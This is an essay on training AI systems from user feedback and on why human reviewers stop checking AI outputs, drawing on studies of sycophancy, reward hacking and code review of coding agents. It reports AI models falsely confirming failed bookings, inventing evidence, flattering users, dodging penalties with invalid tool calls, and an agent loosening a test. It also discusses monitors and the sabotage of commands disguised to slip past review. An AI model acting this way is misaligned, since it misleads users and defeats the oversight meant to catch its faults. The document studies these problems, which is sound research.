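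A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including ones to memory and training data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish how much each change contributed, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

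Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". User ratings had influenced both the training and the decision to release. If training had taught the model to win thumbs-ups at the expense of honesty, a test that counted thumbs-ups was unlikely to catch it.

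OpenAI monitored usage, user feedback and other signals for two days before concluding on Sunday 27 April that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) links the rollback to users' complaints, and OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up.

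Recipients probably helped both to cause the problem and to catch it. Their overall ratings looked fine, but some of them objected in words. The flattery was also easier to catch because anyone could see it by reading a reply. A fault that recipients liked just as much, but that was in a database they couldn't see, might have lasted much longer.

### Live training at Cursor and Meta

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours, running automated tests before each release. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

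Composer also found ways to score well without doing better work, which is known as reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, and those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor saw in monitoring that the agent was editing less, and changed the reward.

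Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A benchmark records the higher score, whereas users trying to get something done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. This argument is good for hacks that annoy users but weaker for the invoicing agent's loosened test, which annoyed nobody for three weeks and may have helped the edit survive. Cursor credits its own monitoring, rather than users' complaints, with catching the problem with the clarifying questions.

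Meta's experiment shows the trade-off more directly. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with the same emphasis on helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
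|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained most on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

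Only one message in a thousand got a heart before the change, so the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. To get them, Meta changed the tone of replies to everyone, including the great majority who never press the button. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading conversations and counting words; the number of hearts went up, so it could not have revealed the problem.

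### Earlier experiments on misleading people

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

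In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to approve of harmful plans such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A developer would learn almost nothing about this from average ratings, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change either.

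Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced some of the harm, but the booking assistant switched from giving false confirmations to talking users out of their trips. Adding ordinary safety training improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harm. The researchers had designed the users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training can do if such people exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

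Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people as judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training on the judgements of people asked to rate outputs, often for pay. The judges had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. After the models were trained, the judges approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs, but the models were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one of the two story setups, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write less readable code that still passed simple tests.

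The story results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. According to their full write-up on ICLR Blogposts, the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model received none of the story. When they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the two story setups and did not repeat the human judging. They also found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming prompts, but they did not rerun that experiment.

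They still accept that training on users' feedback can teach models to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products. Their correction also helps explain when it happens. The model learned to be persuasive when it could not find the answer and the judge scoring it could not check. Those conditions were a mistake in an experiment about reading, but customers are ordinarily in the judge's position when they cannot see whether a booking went through.

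### Waiting for the consequences

One remedy is to ask people for their judgement after they know the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the full product details while the shopper could not. They trained one version on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater learned whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. AI models simulated the shoppers, the ratings and the outcomes during training, and 200 people then tried the finished assistants.

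| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An unsuitable purchase counted as −1, no purchase as 0 and the cheapest suitable item as 1. On average, people would have done better to buy nothing than to follow the assistant trained on immediate ratings. That assistant had learned to claim, for example, that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good.

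The study also offers direct evidence that training on approval makes recipients' ratings less useful for detecting bad advice. With the assistant trained on hindsight feedback, people who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have benefited more. With the other assistant, Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship between immediate ratings and benefit. A larger study might find a weak one, but these ratings were of little use for spotting bad advice.

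Waiting for feedback makes it harder to use in training. The baker complained after three weeks, by which time a developer on Cursor's fastest schedule would have released about a hundred newer versions, and training on outputs from an old version is less reliable. Han and colleagues add that very long-term signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, are much harder to predict from a particular reply. Simulated outcomes avoid the wait, but they have to be realistic, and Liang and colleagues expect simple simulations to struggle with long chains of consequences. Cursor expects some delay anyway as agents take on longer tasks. It expects users to react less often but more clearly, because they will be responding to finished work.

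Hindsight also helps only if the person judging the output learns the consequences. In the shopping study, people who decided not to buy never found out whether the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase.

Kongsilp therefore proposes trusting a user's verdict only where the user can check the result. In the simulation with the hidden database, where agents learned mostly from failures, Kongsilp trained two small models every night. Within a month, the larger one fell from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4%. Bad lessons explain at most part of the drop, because the same model fell to 13% when it learned only from real successes. With three runs of each, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance.

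The simulated shop, where customers did know the outcome, gives clearer evidence that a few mistakes can ruin the training. Of 20 runs that learned from customers' reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended up completing almost no purchases. Four runs with the strictest filter on which reactions to trust did well for two weeks on about two lessons a day, but lost most of their gains by day 60, for reasons Kongsilp could not establish.

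The rule makes most sense when a developer applies it to each quality of an output separately. For example, the colleague's merge of the invoice change could count towards a reward for speed but not towards one for correct sales tax.

### Keeping some reactions out of training

A developer can also train on some reactions and reserve others for raising the alarm. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes the case with a simple calculation. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce a well-behaved model, and a test passes 90% of well-behaved models but only 10% of the others. If the developer trains models to pass the test, and a model can easily learn to pass without behaving well, a pass tells the developer almost nothing and the chance of good behaviour stays near 10%. If the developer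 uses the test only at the end and discards every model that fails, Bayes' rule gives

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%

Only 18% of models would pass, so the developer would need five or six attempts on average. The advantage shrinks quickly with a worse test. If only 1% of models behave well and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance that a model behaves well from 1% to about 2%.

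To achieve this separation, the evidence held back from training has to be of a different kind from users' ratings, such as written complaints, later returns or an expert's audit. Setting aside a random tenth of the ratings would not work, because a model that has learned to flatter the other nine tenths of users will flatter these users too.

Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts, and Han and colleagues suggest using the scores, alongside other checks, to block bad releases. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly for hearts. In the versions it did train that way, both the scores and the hearts rose, so a release check based on either would have passed the chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

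Strictly separating the signals used in training from those held back can waste useful information. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the Alignment Forum post, points out that ordinary training already uses many rough indicators of good behaviour, and argues that some are more useful in training than held back. Accepted code suggestions seem to be one of these, because they are plentiful and programmers can judge them fairly well. Written complaints seem more useful held back, since they are so rare that leaving them out removes little training data.

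Complaints will not stay separate from training by themselves. A developer who keeps adjusting the reward until the complaints stop is also training on them, only more slowly. Complaints are useful only if recipients check the work closely enough to find problems.

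## Why do people stop checking outputs that are usually right?

The colleague who merged the invoice change may have merged dozens of the agent's earlier changes and regretted none of them. Psychologists studied how such a record affects people long before language models existed, often in pilots and industrial plant operators, and they describe two problems. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that is usually right, as when the colleague skimmed fourteen files. Automation bias is following a system's output despite contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The colleague would have shown this bias if they had noticed the loosened test, thought it looked wrong, and merged anyway because the agent had called it routine in its summary.

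A complacent reviewer hasn't seen the evidence of a fault, while a reviewer with automation bias has seen it but given it too little weight, so showing the second reviewer more evidence may not help. A 2026 review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, divides automation bias errors into commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite having contradictory information, and omission, where a clinician fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Omission looks a lot like complacency, so complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research that had mostly treated the two separately, and proposed a model that explains both through attention.

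### Attention, boredom and rarity

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. People who use agents are nearly always in that position, because they hand over tasks so they can do something else. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who often has three or four coding agents working in parallel and looks in on them when he needs to. This leaves his attention free for work that would not get done without it.

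Attention also fades when a person has nothing else to do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (Anyone who has ticked through a review checklist on a Friday afternoon will probably believe this.)

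More fundamentally, Bainbridge argued that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job well. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also warned that automatic controls can hide a failure by compensating for it until it is out of hand, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The invoicing agent made its failure less obvious by loosening the test.

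People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a target, much as baggage screeners do. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. Some laboratory misses are just hasty key presses, which people correct if the experiment lets them, but the effect also appears in skilled work. In one experiment, experts reading mammograms missed 30% of a set of cancers when the cases were mixed into ordinary clinical work, and 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common in the batch. Jeremy Wolfe, in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, suggests that about half of the cancers missed in screening might be missed for this reason.

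People also seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who finds a clumsy variable name in every third pull request may therefore still be poor at noticing a loosened test, and a good record on common faults is little evidence of how well a reviewer catches rare ones.

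People may miss rare targets largely because they get bored and their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 screens for a T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of screens for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the screens, they reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. This finding relies on people's own reports in one dull task. Earlier eye-tracking studies suggested other causes, because searchers often never look at a rare target and sometimes look straight at it and dismiss it.

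Someone reviewing good code, like someone hunting for a T, spends most of the time finding nothing. The tasks are otherwise quite different. A reviewer can reason about which files are risky and check those first, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over.

### When skipping a check makes sense

Some people skip checks because it is the sensible thing for them to do. Let p be the chance that an output is faulty, d the chance that a check finds the fault, L the loss to the checker if the fault gets through, and c the cost of checking. A check pays for that person when

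p × d × L > c

Suppose p is 1%, d is 50% and L is $1,000. A check is worth $5, so a person who would spend $15 worth of time on it is better off skipping it. If the loss to everyone affected is $10,000, the same check is worth $50 and someone should make it. The invoicing company's colleague is in roughly this position, because the shops and their customers bear much of the cost of a tax error. The developer would also learn something from a report, but the colleague gets nothing for that either.

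The table shows an awkward consequence of the formula when an AI system improves. It holds d, L and c fixed, varies the share of faulty outputs, and assumes that recipients check exactly when checking leaves them better off.

| Faulty outputs | Value of a check | Do recipients check? | Faults found per 1,000 outputs | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25.00 | Yes | 25 | 25 |
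| 4% | $20.00 | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| 2.5% | $12.50 | No | 0 | 25 |
| 1% | $5.00 | No | 0 | 10 |

When the developer cuts the share of faulty outputs from 4% to 2.5%, more faults get through, because recipients who used to catch half of them stop checking. The developer also stops receiving fault reports and could easily mistake their absence for success. At 1%, users are better off than they were at 4%, but the developer can't tell this from the reports, which had already fallen to zero. Real people would stop checking at different fault rates, so the change would be more gradual.

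People don't know p, either. They estimate it from the faults they notice, and they notice fewer when they stop checking. The system then seems more reliable, so the next check seems even less worthwhile.

Checking can also use up the time that the automation was meant to save. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) raises the same concern about doctors who start from AI-drafted replies to patients. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors at a large rural health system, and compared AI-written replies with real ones. A doctor who reads every draft closely enough to catch its mistakes may save little time, and can save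 more by reading less closely.

### Doctors and faulty advice

Medicine has some of the best measurements of what people miss, because researchers can plant an error and see who corrects it. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, gives the details. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. This is how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

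| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The prevalence effect can't explain much of this, since 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. The radiologists also had the image in front of them and had to rate it themselves, so this is a fairly pure case of automation bias. No real AI was involved, and the radiologists might soon have stopped trusting a real product that was wrong so often.

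Checking a draft written by a language model is closer to what most recipients do. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. For each of these, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the error properly. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that they reduced mental effort.

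For each faulty draft, seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent it without changing a word, and another four to eight must have edited it but left the error in. The doctors who edited a draft may not have checked it for errors either.

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* studied a small group of 20 doctors from 13 clinics in one hospital system, and no actual patient would suffer if they missed an error. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which should have made the errors easier to catch than in a system that is nearly always right.

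Trials of diagnostic advice give similar results. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which doctors using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review from September 2026, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than no advice. The review adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Giving them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help, according to the review, and sometimes increases their trust in a wrong answer.

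These results are compatible with people being right to use the advice. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor alone is right 70% of the time, 90% of the time with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. If the AI is right nine times in ten, the doctor's accuracy with it is

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

Recipients can make better decisions while becoming worse overseers. Patients are better off with a doctor who listens to the AI, but that doctor corrects fewer of the AI's mistakes, and those are the cases a developer would like to hear about.

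In the 2025 study *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors made a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning made no difference. The estimates are extremely imprecise, and a doctor whose diagnosis stayed the same may have been right to ignore the model. But the doctors were also more likely to give the biased answers neutral or negative ratings. They seem to have sensed a problem even though their diagnoses didn't improve, so a developer might have learned more from their ratings than from their diagnoses.

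People don't always do what an AI tells them, and doctors can ignore even good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, reports signs of over-reliance in its simulated consultations. It also cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

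### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents require many small approvals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally shows its user a permission prompt before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

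If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve about 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone has stopped reading. To find out whether people are checking, someone has to know which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. One would expect this decline from research on vigilance.

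An automated monitor that Anthropic built for the purpose blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the monitor missed, so combining the two would have raised the total to 943.

The 13.6% detection rate may not hold for all users. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so L was close to zero. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be easy to recognise. Anthropic was also arguing for making the monitor the default in its own product. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the monitor let 17% through, and Anthropic conceded that the monitor was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully read every prompt. Some of those 52 cases were recorded because an employee had refused the action, so people do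 catch some real cases.

Evidence from actual use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work, so the gap may not be entirely due to the monitor.

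Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned permissions off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A developer who treats approvals as feedback learns little from a user who clicks without looking and nothing from one who has switched the prompts off.

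Anthropic's own staff behave in much the same way. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 considers whether the model could work against the company from inside. It says employees' review of commands is weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious and people become less cautious. Most users let the agent change code and run simple commands, such as tests, without asking, though employees still often skim or read what it writes. These employees work at an AI company and have an unusual interest in catching a misbehaving model. Researchers have also tested how other developers fare against an agent trying to sabotage them.

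The cost condition explains part of this. Suppose one command in 10,000 would do $1,000 of damage. A check that always caught it would save an average of ten cents per command, but if the check takes ten seconds, it costs twenty cents of the time of an engineer paid $72 an hour. Most people have never done this calculation, but they act as if they had. But the rare harmful command may delete a database that a whole company depends on, and the person who approved it bears only a small part of that loss.

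People also stop checking carefully when they review larger pieces of work. Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the technology company Infineo, told TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that AI agents could generate dozens of pull requests a day, and that people end up approving them in bulk just to get through them. He guessed that "maybe 99%" of what reviewers see is fine. He thinks overwhelmed reviewers are a bigger threat to ordinary companies than agents that set out to manipulate them.

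### What keeps people checking

Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its permission prompts. Plans come up less often, users can understand them, and approving a bad one may waste hours. Plans are also more likely to need changing, if only because the user has a different preference. So the same people who approve commands with little scrutiny will check something closely when the check is likely to be worthwhile.

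Experience helps people resist bad advice. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones, though their accuracy still fell by nearly half. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, published in October 2026, found a much larger advantage in breast imaging, where more advanced trainees had about a tenth of the odds of being misled. The study had only 20 trainees, who read written cases instead of looking at scans, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Experience helps less when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies showing that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets in those conditions.

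Accountability changes what people choose to check. Anthropic reports that Kai, an engineer, lets agents run without approval prompts for all of his own coding. When an agent reviews a pull request on his behalf, he turns the prompts back on and goes through its actions himself, because the work affects other teams. This is only one example from a company's promotional material, but his behaviour makes sense, since his own reputation is now part of L. Accountability has less effect once a person is already looking. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones, by as much as before. Making people wait before they could answer didn't eliminate this gap, but planting known targets among the real ones reduced it.

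People check more when they have recently seen a system fail. The strongest example comes from *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, which reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. When errors are that likely, checking is clearly worthwhile. Omissions were probably harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

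Early use of AI-drafted messages to patients looks similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, from May 2026, found that clinicians in real hospital pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. This is more encouraging than Biro's simulation, where some doctors sent faulty drafts unedited. But the pilots don't show whether clinicians found the dangerous errors, and several doctors in the simulation edited a draft without finding the dangerous error in it.

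The caution may also wear off. Anthropic notes that its employees are especially inclined to report problems during their first few days with a new model. The model may have more problems then, or people may pay more attention because they don't yet know what to expect. Either way, a developer can expect fewer reports later, even about faults that are still there.

High stakes help if the person knows which outputs are high-stakes. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a 2023 study, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than the others. But when reward and frequency had opposing effects, frequency's was stronger. Wolfe says in Scientific American that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over the prevalence effect, and that telling yourself a rare target is important isn't enough to overcome it.

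People in the reward study and in airport screening at least know what they are looking for. The colleague reviewing the invoice change knew that tax errors were serious but had no reason to think this pull request contained one, and the passing tests suggested it didn't.

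## How well do developers catch faults and sabotage by coding agents?

The best records of people accepting or rejecting AI work come from code review. GitHub, a website where a large share of open-source projects keep their code, shows each public pull request with its reviewers' comments and whether the project merged it, so researchers can count how often people look at agents' work. Counting the faults that people miss is harder, because someone has to know where the faults are. The best evidence on sabotage, in which an AI system deliberately works against the people it is working for, comes from an experiment where researchers arranged the sabotage.

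### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer usually has the changed lines, a description that the agent often wrote, and the results of automatic tests. The colleague in the invoice example could have found the loosened test by reading all fourteen files. But the code contained no trace of the agent's forty thousand requests to the hobbyist's website, so no code review could have found them.

The engineer who runs a coding agent may also be asked to approve its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they check agents' code and actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as a destructive command or access to a file containing passwords, without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could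 easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more actions. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and they may have interpreted "close review" differently.

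### How often people review agents' code

Many studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. Researchers usually study only the 33,596 in projects with at least 100 stars, which are user bookmarks that roughly measure popularity.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked at who had reviewed these pull requests. They then compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both:

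| | Agents, all popular projects | Agents, projects with both | People, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviews by AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human review | 16% | 30% | 31% |

84% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review, but within the same projects, people reviewed agents' work about as often as they reviewed each other's. Some reviewers also read a change and merge it without writing anything, which looks the same in the record as merging it unread.

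About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests gave instructions to an AI, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues call this steering. A reviewer may read every line before steering the agent, or may just pass on an error message. Either way, the comment is an instruction to finish the work and may contain little about what the agent did wrong.

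When people do discuss an agent's code, they seem to discuss it for slightly longer. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over human-written code. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code, so these may be unusually troublesome changes that someone thought worth discussing.

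*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined pull requests merged into open-source AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026. Throughout that period, about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use received a human review. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Accounts that submitted hundreds of changes with automated tools had much lower review rates, under 30% by one measure.

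By June 2026, reviewers left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor went from submitting a given amount of code to submitting 2.83 times as much. If reviewers had left the same number of comments per contributor, comments per line would have fallen to 35% of the earlier rate. So reviewers may be working about as hard as before, but with their effort spread over more code.

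### Why studies of the same data disagree

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed a different collection of GitHub projects and found that review was improving. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to 14%, the usual figure for people's pull requests. They also note that studies based on AIDev contradict each other on basic points, including whether agents' changes are larger than people's and whether projects accept them more often.

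Much of the disagreement comes from choices about what to count. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests in AIDev from projects with at least 500 stars. All but 1,249 of them (89%) had human comments. Duma's team found human reviews on 16% of the pull requests it studied. The two studies used different projects and seem to have counted different kinds of comment, so either figure alone could mislead a reader.

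The mix of agents matters too. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests in popular projects, while Claude Code wrote 459. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects, and the agents' results differed enormously:

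| Agent | Closed pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

Projects merged 77% of these pull requests overall, but only 55% when Codex's are excluded. This doesn't mean that Codex wrote better code than Devin, because a developer who has an agent work privately and opens a pull request only when satisfied will merge a larger share than one who lets the agent submit whatever it produces. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that AIDev doesn't separate agents that a person set to work from agents acting on their own.

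Researchers also have to decide who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal's team found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. If that developer is an independent reviewer, agents' work gets more independent review than people's. If the developer is really the author, it gets less. (In the invoice example, a colleague did the review, so this problem doesn't arise. It would if the engineer had merged the change alone.)

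The human comparison group is also incomplete and partly mislabelled. AIDev includes 6,618 pull requests labelled as human but not their reviews or comments, which researchers have to collect separately, according to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026). Duma's team checked the labels and removed 1,044 pull requests, nearly one in six, because bots or AI agents had written them.

### Trust or inattention

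*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that reviewers relax over time. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people in AIDev, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agents' pull requests. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

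Yu and colleagues think that habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. That argument seems weak, because someone who approves a change usually has fewer objections to write down, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read as carefully as before. The time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that probably measures how long changes waited in a queue. The agents were also updated during the study, so their code may have deserved more approvals. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) again found approval rising with experience, but the wording of comments didn't show the drop in effort the study had predicted.

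This finding and Agarwal's can both be true, because more pull requests may now get some human review while each experienced reviewer becomes quicker to approve.

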